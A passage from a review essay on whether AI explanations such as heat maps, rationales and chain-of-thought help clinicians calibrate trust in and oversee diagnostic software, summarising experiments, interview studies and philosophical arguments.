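Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for text runs from 2 to 22). They also may not reflect the format alone, because people who saw text or charts took part in a second round, in which a real model had replaced the simulated AI. Still, the formats that took longest to read were also the most persuasive, so spending a long time on an explanation does not prove that someone read it critically.

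The time explanations take also matters at work. In the analysis, final decisions took about four times as long with text explanations as with none. If a doctor needs 4 seconds to consider a bare flag and 16 to consider one with a written rationale, the rationales will add 20 minutes to her review of 100 flagged scans.

### When clinicians want explanations

Two interview studies from 2026 asked clinicians when an explanation would be worth that time. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) spoke to seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care and showed them a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead.

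Six of the 14 clinicians said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed than when it has to tell pneumonia from another lung disease. Two thought junior staff needed explanations more. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Seven also thought explanations could relieve an overloaded clinician or prompt a safety check.

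The clinicians cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. When two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, they mostly weren't troubled, because they would examine the patient anyway. But every alert in the scenarios was correct, and the clinicians might have minded the conflicting reasons more after a few false alarms.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up that showed the risk of treatment failure for three hypothetical patients. One clinician said they would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and they had judged the risk to be moderate or low, but probably not if the two ratings matched. Spillner's participants behaved similarly,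 though they were lay people doing an unrelated task.

Some of the HIV clinicians wanted explanations for a different purpose, to decide which of a patient's problems to address first. If half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, one said, they would fix that before anything else. This is sensible, but the mock-up used LIME, which explains the model's prediction rather than the patient's condition. Attributing a large share of the predicted risk to transport doesn't establish that arranging lifts would prevent the treatment from failing.

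Giving explanations only on request would suit most of these preferences and save people much reading. But clinicians would seldom ask about advice they agreed with, so mistakes they shared with the AI would go unexamined. Using explanations to support junior staff is also a problem, because they are the least able to notice when a plausible explanation is wrong. Both studies recorded what clinicians expected to want, and neither tested whether explanations at those moments improved their decisions.

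### Hours into the shift

Busy staff may not open the software at all. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Understanding acute vertigo in emergency care in a large London teaching hospital* said that a tool that added to time pressure was unlikely to be widely adopted. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that measured something similar during real work at an Israeli hospital. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two emergency units, one of which had SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models.

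Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Separately, each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would use it by 28%. If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

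Yesil blames fatigue, but the figures alone don't show the cause. Doctors may have had more patients later in the shift, or fewer new decisions to make about them. They were more likely to use SHAKED when consulting radiology. Yesil interprets this as saving it for complex decisions, much as the Australian clinicians said they would with explanations.

The trial bears on explanations only indirectly. It compared a unit with the AI to a unit without it, so it didn't test the effect of adding explanations to the advice. The figures cover use of the system rather than trust in it or reliance on its advice. They do show that when a good tool takes effort to use, doctors may not open it and so won't see its explanations.

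This seems to contradict the night shift example, in which a crowded department made a doctor follow more of the software's flags. But those flags appeared automatically, whereas doctors had to choose to use SHAKED. Workload may well make people accept advice that is already in front of them and skip anything they have to look for. If so, a tired doctor would accept the flag without opening an optional explanation.

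Extra steps could have the same problem. *בני אדם טועים יותר* (Hebrew for "Humans Make More Mistakes"; שחף, 2026), an article published in partnership with the hospital, reports that SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, wants such systems to leave doctors a step in the reasoning that they must complete themselves. He fears that constant help will erode their ability to decide. This is effectively cognitive forcing, and it would require more effort from doctors who had already stopped opening the program.

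Of these studies, only SHAKED's trial took place during patient care. The others used simulated tasks, though some were closer to real work than others.

| Study | Participants | AI | Real patient care | Compared advice with and without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | Simulated | No | No |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Veterinary radiologists | Real model, past X-rays | No | No |
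| Spillner and colleagues (2026) | Online participants | Simulated | No | Yes |
| Spillner and colleagues (2025) | Online participants | Simulated, then a real model | No | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Intensive-care clinicians | Prototype with real examples | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | HIV-care clinicians | Static mock-up | No | No |
| SHAKED trial | Emergency doctors | Working system | Yes | No |

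The two studies that isolated the effect of explanations used lay people with nothing at stake, and the study of real patients did not isolate that effect. A hospital whose software has optional explanations could start to fill this gap without a new experiment, by logging the hour of the shift when doctors open an explanation and whether they then accept or reject the flag.

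## Learned trust: how it forms and changes with use

A doctor's learned trust in the software depends on what she knows about that particular system. Over a few months of use, she may see it catch a thin bleed she had missed, or flag the same harmless vein twice in a week. Each of these cases changes her trust, but that trust began to form before she saw any of them.

### Before the first case

A doctor's initial trust can come from the software's reputation, a stated accuracy or a training session. We can treat this initial trust as a number of imaginary past cases. Suppose two doctors hear that the software is 95% accurate. The first gives this claim as much weight as 100 cases she had watched herself, and the second gives it the weight of 10. Both then see the software get 14 of 20 scans right, or 70%. The first doctor's estimate falls only to 91% (109 of 120), while the second's falls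 to 78% (23.5 of 30). Trust based on a strong reputation can therefore stay high through several weeks of poor results.

The way an AI's accuracy is worded may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 175 students imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples with an AI's help. Some had read that the AI was 80% correct, some that it was 20% wrong, and some had read nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are logically the same, but only the second draws attention to errors, and the paper reports that such a warning made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

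Training could do more than a single figure, since it can show people what the errors look like, but the evidence for this is thin. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which every physician had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. One group then received ChatGPT-4o's advice unaltered, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The trial can show how much wrong advice harms trained doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but not whether the training protected them, because it had no untrained group.

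Users need some introduction to the explanations themselves. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and nurses a prototype that predicts when a patient with heart failure is about to deteriorate. One of its explanations was a table of three counterfactuals, each with slightly different blood values and a different risk. Six of the 15 at first mistook the rows for one patient's results over time. A doctor who made that mistake while working alone might think her patient was already improving. One cardiologist suggested using such examples in the tutorial, where somebody could explain them.

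In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) observed five clinical psychologists in Denmark as they first tried a model that suggests which of four online treatments a patient needs. The model showed how uncertain each prediction was and which details counted for and against it. The psychologists found this close to how they reason, and it helped them trust the model, but only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview. They also wanted continuing data on how well the model performed.

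Kelly and colleagues use a distinction from Jacovi and colleagues that explains why the psychologists wanted both. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model's reasoning makes sense, and extrinsic trust comes from evidence that its answers are right. An explanation can provide intrinsic trust from the first day of use, but a model that reasons like a psychologist can also make the same mistakes as one. The patients in these sessions were invented, and the sessions tested whether the model's reasoning seemed sensible, not whether its suggestions worked.

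### One figure or two

Suppose the head-scan software gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 scans. Twenty of the scans contain artefacts, such as streaks from a metal clip or blurring because the patient moved.

| | Ordinary scans | Scans with artefacts | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of scans** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Software is right** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 40% | 80% |

A doctor who sees only whether each of the software's answers was right learns its overall accuracy, 80%. She will trust it slightly too little on ordinary scans and far too much on scans with artefacts. Another doctor also sees heat maps, and notices that when the software is wrong, the map often highlights a streak artefact. She can learn that the software is 90% accurate on ordinary scans and 40% accurate on those with artefacts.

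If the first doctor accepts every answer from the AI, she is right 80 times. The second can accept its answers on ordinary scans and read the 20 with artefacts herself. If she reads 15 of those correctly, she is right 87 times in total. She also gives the AI's wrong answer only on 8 ordinary scans and on any scans with artefacts where she makes the same mistake.

Two figures are also more useful than one when conditions change. On a night when half the patients can't lie still, the software's overall accuracy falls to 65%, although the software hasn't changed. The first doctor's figure of 80% is now 15 points too high, but the second doctor's two figures are still correct.

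For this to work, the doctor has to find out, for enough scans, whether the software was right. Suppose she learns the outcome of only 25 of the 100 scans, five of them with artefacts. The software is right on only 40% of scans with artefacts, but there is a 32% chance that it was right on at least three of these five. About one doctor in three would then see no sign of the problem, or conclude that the software handles artefacts quite well.

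The heat maps also have to be faithful. An unfaithful map could hide the link between errors and streaks, or lead her to infer a false rule, such as that the software fails near large veins. She must be able to recognise an artefact before she decides, and remember earlier cases well enough to notice what they had in common. The pattern has to last too, because both figures may be out of date after an update or a change of scanner.

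A doctor might notice the pattern without any explanation, because she can see the streaks herself. But scans differ in many other ways, such as the patient's age, the scanner and the time of day, and some of these differences will coincide with errors by chance. The map helps her judge which difference to watch. The hospital could also measure the software's accuracy on scans with and without streaks and tell her both figures.

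### Telling people where the AI is weak

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to that last option. The 272 participants judged from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and then 40 for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

One group worked without the AI, and another saw only its predictions. A third also read that the AI was 80% accurate, and a fourth saw its confidence in each prediction. The last group saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people, such as 82.5%. To get this second figure, the researchers trained a simple model, a decision tree, to group people according to where the AI tended to make mistakes.

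| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed it by about 31%, but barely affected the score. The artefact example suggests this would happen, since a single figure gives people a reason to accept more advice but doesn't help them choose which advice to accept. The groups with case-by-case information did significantly better than people without AI, and slightly better than the AI alone. The benefit was small, though, and judging by the spread of the scores, the similar-cases group's 2.5-point lead over people who saw only predictions could be chance.

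*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment to doctors and recommends showing how a system has performed on similar past cases. According to its abstract, this information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results are less favourable. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors in the main task so that four came with a high accuracy figure for similar people and four with a low one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw this figure had about 45% lower odds of following a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but almost twice the odds when it was high.

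Confidence scores had the same two effects. They multiplied the odds of following a confident error by 2.8, while showing accuracy on similar cases multiplied those odds by 1.9, but the difference was not significant. The confidence group also had the highest average score, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either kind of information. It does suggest that both are better than a single overall figure, and that people will believe either one when it is misleading.

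The same would happen with the head scans. A doctor who has learned that the system is right on 90% of ordinary scans will be less suspicious of the 8 errors among them than a doctor who has learned only that it is right on 80% of all scans. People who know where a system is weak are more careful there and less careful elsewhere.

### Noticing an error without feedback

Doctors in hospitals often can't find out quickly whether the software was right, but they may still suspect an error when its answer isn't what they expected. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, in which 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm gave each applicant a suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

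Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five details about the applicant, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well, so a careful participant could catch the mistake by noticing, for example, a strongly negative bar for an above-average grade.

Participants trusted the algorithm less when its scores were inaccurate (2.53 out of 5, compared with 2.97), and their own ratings moved further from its scores (27 points, compared with 15). In the statistical analysis, the sense that a score was unexpected accounted for the whole fall in trust but only 43% of the effect on ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues think anchoring may explain some of the remainder.

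The bar charts didn't help people notice errors. People who saw them said they understood the algorithm better, but they trusted it about as much as people without explanations did and found its inaccurate scores no more surprising. Their own ratings were also closer to the inaccurate scores, though explanations made little difference to ratings when the scores were accurate. This may make learning harder, because someone who half accepts a wrong score has less of a discrepancy to learn from.

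The claim about expectations is weaker than it looks. Participants answered the trust and expectation questions together, just after rating each applicant. Anyone who disagreed with a score would probably give a low answer to both, so calling a score "unexpected" may mean little more than disagreeing with it. The researchers had also registered a different plan and made expectations central to the analysis only while writing the paper. The finding that explanations kept people closer to wrong scores also came from an exploratory analysis, but it agrees with several earlier experiments, including those on moles and school results.

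### When outcomes contradict the AI

Feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient had recovered.

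The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
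|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: share given the drug** | 89% | 56% |
| **Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50)** | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Experiment 2: share given the drug** | 78% | 37% |
| **Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0)** | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians on average followed the labels and believed that the drug worked better for the group the AI had favoured. In the second, they also believed that the drug worked, although it had no effect. Their general attitudes to AI, which the researchers measured in the first experiment, did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug.

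One reason may be that following the labels produced results that seemed to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 48% of the others, because more of the first group received the drug. A physician who roughly counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered 70% of the time in both groups. This explanation can't account for the results of the second experiment, where patients recovered equally often whatever the physicians did.

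These experiments tested how physicians learn from outcomes without explanations, so they can't show whether explanations would have helped. A plausible reason for each label, such as a blood marker, might well have made the physicians more confident in the label. A small table of recovery rates among treated patients would probably have been more useful, though it would be evidence about the AI's record and wouldn't explain how the AI chose the labels.

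Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But that would justify only their treatment decisions, not rating a useless drug at 67.6 after seeing 60 outcomes. The task was also much simpler than clinical work, where doctors consider a patient's history and may wait weeks for a result, so they might learn better or worse in practice.

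### How trust falls and recovers

In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 short written cases. Each case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which participants accepted or rejected. They then rated their trust, learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost ten points. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were wrong.

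The first four recommendations were right, and in one series of cases average trust was 5.38 out of 7 after the fourth. It dropped to 3.56 at the fifth, which was wrong, and the other series showed a similar drop. Participants gave these ratings before they received feedback on the fifth case, so they were reacting to a recommendation that seemed wrong rather than to a confirmed error, much as Hunsicker's participants reacted to an unexpected score. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the fifth recommendation.

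Over the whole session, participants accepted about 84% of the AI's right recommendations and half of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They made the correct decision about 66% of the time. Rejecting every recommendation would have been correct 52% of the time, because the AI was wrong more often than right. Participants received feedback after every case, but the difference between their trust in right and wrong recommendations showed no reliable change over the session, and many were still accepting the AI's errors at the end.

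Trust then changed differently in the two series, ending at 3.21 in the first and 4.32 in the second, although both had the same number of errors. The series used different cases, placed some errors at different points, and only the second had a 45-second time limit, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. High trust in one recommendation also tended to be followed by high trust in the next. This could mean that impressions carry over, or just that some people give higher ratings than others.

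The sample was small, and the trust score included a question about how likely people were to act on the recommendation, so it partly measured intended reliance. Choudhury and colleagues also didn't vary explanations. They cite experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor system, and sometimes fell even as the system improved.

Explanations might slow or limit a loss of trust, and some researchers hope explanations can compensate for an unreliable system. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations and reliability together in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 lung cases with a conversational AI, which was wrong more often in one half of the cases than in the other. The AI presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text.

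Reliability had the larger effect on trust, which averaged 4.66 out of 5 with the more reliable version and 2.72 with the less reliable one. Format also affected trust, with averages ranging from 3.02 for tables to 4.17 for highlighted text. But it had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, which was above 95% with every format. The effect of format on trust also did not differ significantly between the two versions. Highlighted text seems to have made doctors trust the AI more in general, without helping them adjust their trust to its reliability.

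Every doctor had some kind of explanation, so the study can't show how advice with explanations compares with advice alone. With only 22 doctors, it could also have missed a moderate interaction between format and reliability. The exact size of the reliability effect is uncertain too, because the standard deviation reported for the 4.66 average (1.10) is only just possible on a scale from 1 to 5 and would require almost every score to be 1 or 5.

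With a decision tree, doctors also took longer per case when the AI was unreliable (107 seconds) than when it was reliable (79 seconds). Chu and colleagues suggest that the doctors were checking the AI's advice more carefully. If so, the lower trust did some good, and a format that restored it without improving the AI would have removed a useful precaution.

Repairing trust helps only when the system deserves it. In the artefact example, showing a doctor that the week's three errors all involved streaks could restore her trust in the system's answers on ordinary scans and leave her suspicious of its answers on streaked ones.

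She might then stay suspicious for too long. Suppose an update raises the software's accuracy on scans with artefacts from 40% to 90%. If she has stopped looking at its answers on these scans, she will get no evidence that they have improved. The hospital would have to tell her about the update and show her some results. An explanation that did not point to the streaks might also persuade her to look again, but she would still need outcomes to know whether the new answers were right.

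### Exposure or explanation

In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, participants made better decisions with case-by-case information but did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn how much to rely on a system more from exposure to it than from explanations.

Five of the 15 clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues similarly said that trust in such a system grows slowly and depends on continuous use. They thought explanations could make this process easier but could not replace it. The psychologists in Kelly's study gave explanations a larger role, at least at the start, and wanted performance data to maintain their trust later.

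However, the experiment doesn't separate exposure from explanation. All the participants with AI had the same exposure, 50 cases with feedback after each, and the groups differed only in what they learned about the AI. If exposure had been enough, the people who saw only predictions should have caught up with the rest. Whether accuracy on similar cases counts as an explanation depends partly on the definition. It helps people decide when to doubt the AI but doesn't show why the AI gave an answer, so under the definition used here it is closer to a confidence score. The result is then a reason to prefer information about reliability to no information, but it provides little evidence about heat maps or written rationales, which no participants saw.

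The lack of a difference in reported understanding is also weak evidence, because each group had only about 50 people, who rated their agreement with four statements. Hunsicker's participants reported better understanding when they had explanations, but this didn't help them catch errors. How well people feel they understand a system seems to be a poor guide to how well they use it, whichever way they learned.

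The interviews are limited in a different way, because participants who spoke about trust growing over time were describing what they expected. The heart specialists had seen a prototype's prediction for one patient, and eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. The psychologists had spent an hour with their prototype. Trust may grow with use as they expected, but that wouldn't necessarily make it warranted. A doctor can become comfortable with a program simply because she uses it daily and rarely hears about its mistakes.

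Vinas's physicians saw 60 cases and Choudhury's participants saw 21, with feedback on each, yet both groups still followed a great deal of bad advice. This is evidence against relying on exposure alone, although each of these experiments lasted only a single session. The SHAKED trial in emergency care ran for four weeks, but it measured use rather than trust.

A doctor probably learns different things from outcomes and explanations. Outcomes show how often the software is right, while a faithful explanation can suggest which cases to count separately. She needs the outcomes even when she has an explanation, because without them she can't tell whether a streak highlighted by the heat map is a reason to reject the software's answer or a harmless coincidence. A hospital could give her both in a monthly review of the software's errors, with the heat map and final diagnosis for each. The review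 should also include a sample of correct answers, so she can see how often the software is right about scans with streaks.

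## Does justified trust under human oversight require explanations?

Explanations often fail to help people catch wrong advice. Even so, it can seem obvious that nobody should oversee a system without knowing why it advises what it does. The case for requiring explanations rests on four premises:

1. An overseer must be able to tell when advice is wrong.
2. To tell this, she has to know why the system gave the advice.
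3. The available explanations show why.
4. People use these explanations to find errors.

If a doctor can recognise that the AI's flag is wrong without knowing the reason for it, she doesn't need an explanation. If she does need the reason, but the heat map shows a false reason or she ignores it, requiring heat maps won't make her a better overseer.

### Spotting errors

People can be justified in following advice they can't check. Few people could tell whether a particular thermometer reading was wrong, but they can trust it because thermometers have a good record. A doctor may likewise be justified in accepting every flag from software that is right more often than she is, if that record is why she trusts it. But her approval then adds nothing, because the hospital would get the same decisions without her. Being able to check advice is therefore unnecessary for justified trust, but necessary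 for any oversight that is supposed to catch errors.

As software improves, it also becomes harder for a doctor to correct more errors than she introduces. Suppose she catches 60% of the software's errors on 100 scans with yes-or-no advice. If the software is right on 80 scans, she corrects 12 errors, and she does more harm than good if she overrules more than 12 of the 80 right answers (15%). If it is right on 95, she corrects only 3 errors, and the limit falls to 3 of the 95 right answers (about 3%). An explanation that made her slightly more suspicious of all the advice could easily push her past that limit.

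A hospital can also oversee the software without catching errors as they happen, by comparing each month's flags with the final diagnoses and switching off the program if its accuracy has dropped. This protects later patients, but not those whose scans the program misreads before the hospital switches it off.

### Evidence from trials or an explanation

A doctor who can see that the software has flagged a vein by mistake can catch the error without knowing why the software made it. A second reader or a follow-up scan can also expose the mistake. The second premise is therefore too strong as stated. It is harder to say whether the doctor needs to know the software's reason when she can't check the answer herself.

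*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out two answers. On the Validation View, clinicians are justified in using an AI's output if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, they are justified in using the output of a black box, a model too complex for people to follow, only if they also get an explanation that lets them understand why the model produced it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any trend towards one over the six years the publications covered.

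Supporters of the Validation View often compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that these drugs are effective. The philosopher Alex John London argues that much of medicine is like this, and that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing.

The best reply is that a drug trial in one hospital is usually a better guide to results in the next hospital than a software test is. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a Google program that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit photographs. In clinics, where many photographs were blurred or off-centre, the program often could not read them and became a burden to the nurses.

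However, testing the program in the clinics would have revealed that problem, whereas an explanation of each result would not have solved it. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that if developers disclose the ages and ethnicities of the people in the training data, a clinician can compare them with her patient's without knowing how the model reached its answer.

Drug trials also set a higher standard than much AI testing meets, because they measure what happens to patients, while many tests of AI measure only the software's accuracy. In the gestational age study, clinicians who saw the model's estimates were still much less accurate than the model alone. To justify using such a model in a clinic, researchers would have to test clinicians working with it. Even if a trial found that 95% of flags were right, the doctor wouldn't know which ones were wrong. The trial could justify her in accepting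 a flag, but it would help her oversee the software only if it also identified the kinds of scan on which the software does badly.

### The conversation with the patient

Holm's main argument for explanations is more about shared decisions than about errors. He uses a case from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque but accurate AI ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system has a good record and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is likely to be better than a less drastic one. Holm thinks this is too little for an informed choice. He accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions that doctor and patient don't have to deliberate on together.

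A supporter of the Validation View could reply that the woman needs medical reasons, but they don't have to be the model's reasons. Her doctor can discuss the tumour, her family history and how similar patients fared after each operation. Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for explanations assume that people who use AI use nothing else. If the doctor finds no support for the operation beyond the AI's ranking, the woman has grounds for a second opinion, whether or not the ranking comes with an explanation.

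This reply is weakest when the AI has found a pattern that doctors don't know about, which is also where AI could be most valuable. The doctor then has no independent reasons to offer, and the patient has to decide based on the system's record, much as she would with a drug whose mechanism is unknown. Some patients may accept that and others may not, so it seems wrong to rule it out for everyone. When the immediate question is whether a scan shows bleeding in the skull, the patient's values matter less and the case for relying on validation is stronger.

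Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, would require both thorough testing in real clinics and explanations that are useful without being exhaustive. She would accept less explanation where little is at stake, as with software that helps prioritise patients referred for knee scans. This compromise is sensible for patients' understanding but less convincing as a way to catch errors, because a persuasive explanation of wrong advice also does more harm when the stakes are high.

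### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning think both sides expect too much from a single number or picture. An accuracy score or a heat map means little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who built the system. They compare such evidence to a consent form before surgery. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, patients accept the form, which would not create trust by itself, because they already trust the training, certification and professional codes behind the surgeon.

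They therefore propose institutional explanations, which describe how people built and tested a system, what value judgements went into its design, how clinicians contributed, how clinicians should use it, and who keeps it accurate over time. For the head-scan software, the doctor might learn from such an explanation that the developers tested it at three hospitals, that it does badly when patients move, and that they set it to miss few bleeds, which means it raises many false alarms. A doctor who knows about this setting has good reason to treat a flag as less certain than the absence of one.

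In one of their examples, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, but this was because hospitals tended to give them intensive care immediately, so it would be dangerous to send them home based on the prediction. A list of feature weights could alert a doctor to the problem by showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. To understand why it did, she would need to know how hospitals had treated the patients in the data.

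Institutional explanations suit the trust that a doctor places in software because the hospital chose it. They can also make that trust warranted if the testing was good and the account is honest. But the company that sells the software usually knows most about how it was made, and it has an interest in giving a flattering account. The proposal is also philosophical and comes without an experiment showing that such explanations improve decisions. The nearest evidence is the experiment on income predictions, in which information about the AI's accuracy on similar people had mixed effects. An institutional explanation can warn the doctor about blurred scans in general, but it can't reveal an unexpected error on a clear scan.

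### Does the explanation show the model's reasons?

The third premise holds only if the available explanations are faithful. Many methods, such as LIME, describe a simpler model that approximates the original, and the two models can produce the same output in different ways.

Suppose the head-scan software has learned that scans from a portable scanner often show a bleed, so it raises its estimate whenever it detects that scanner's grainy texture. A second model, used to explain the software's flags, considers only brightness, shape and the patient's age. It gives the same answer as the software on 95 of 100 scans, because most patients scanned on the portable machine do have bright patches. When the software flags a scan, the second model lists "bright crescent" as the reason, and the doctor sees a crescent and finds the reason sensible. If someone darkened the crescent and the software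 still reported an 80% chance of a bleed, that would show the explanation was unfaithful, but she can't run that test during a shift. If the hospital starts using the portable scanner for routine patients, false alarms will increase, and the explanations will still cite brightness.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" to some extent, since a second model that matched the first perfectly would be the same model. Holm replies that science often explains things with simplified models. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand how pressure changes with temperature. So an inexact explanation can still be a real one. But physicists know under what conditions the gas law fails, while doctors don't have comparable knowledge about heat maps. Holm accepts that explanation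 methods still have to reach the standard of well-tested scientific models.

Even a faithful heat map shows only which areas of an image influenced the model's output, not which features in those areas did. The doctor has to guess the features, and will probably assume that the model used the ones she noticed herself. Added text could identify them, but only if it were more reliably faithful than the rationales in the experiment on moles and rashes.

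In an early and influential paper on this worry in medicine, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current methods were unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when doctors made decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous testing, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and warned against making explainability a requirement. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues, also in 2021, used the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression such explanations leave.

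Tests of heat maps give some support to these doubts. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. A doctor therefore shouldn't treat the coloured region as a reliable outline of the disease. The finding is not direct evidence that the maps were unfaithful, because if a model reached its answer by looking at the wrong part of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight that part.

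### Chain-of-thought

Language models raise the same problem in a more persuasive form. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) discusses chain-of-thought, the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. This text gives the model room for extra computation and often makes the answer more accurate. It also looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, but several studies have found that it isn't always a faithful one. Many users see only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

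Chain-of-thought has an advantage over a rationale written afterwards because the model can use it to produce the answer. But it may still leave out the most important influence on that answer. For example, a model could generate three paragraphs about the density and shape of a crescent when the words "known subdural" in the referral letter had largely determined its answer.

Lack and colleagues are mainly concerned with cognitive deference, which in a clinic means giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. They propose that this happens in two steps. First, when a model's text seems to reconsider an assumption, people see the model as something that thinks and so could make a judgement for them. Second, people defer to the model if they also believe it knows more than they do. Its answer may then replace their own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it.

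The paper makes a conceptual argument without a new experiment, and it accepts that chain-of-thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. Some of the research it cites is suggestive. In a study by Ding and colleagues, for example, citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random. But the paper's conclusion that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons is too sweeping. A language model's rationales did seem to help students with logic questions. An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if the reader can check each step, as with a route through a maze. The advice makes more sense for a head scan, where a fluent paragraph about a crescent doesn't make it easier to tell blood from a vein.

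### Do clinicians use explanations to find errors?

The best-known test of the fourth premise in medicine is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023). It examined whether clinicians would, as regulators had hoped, notice that an AI was biased if they could see what it was responding to.

The researchers surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They had no help with two cases, an AI's predictions for six, and advice from a hypothetical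 colleague for one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

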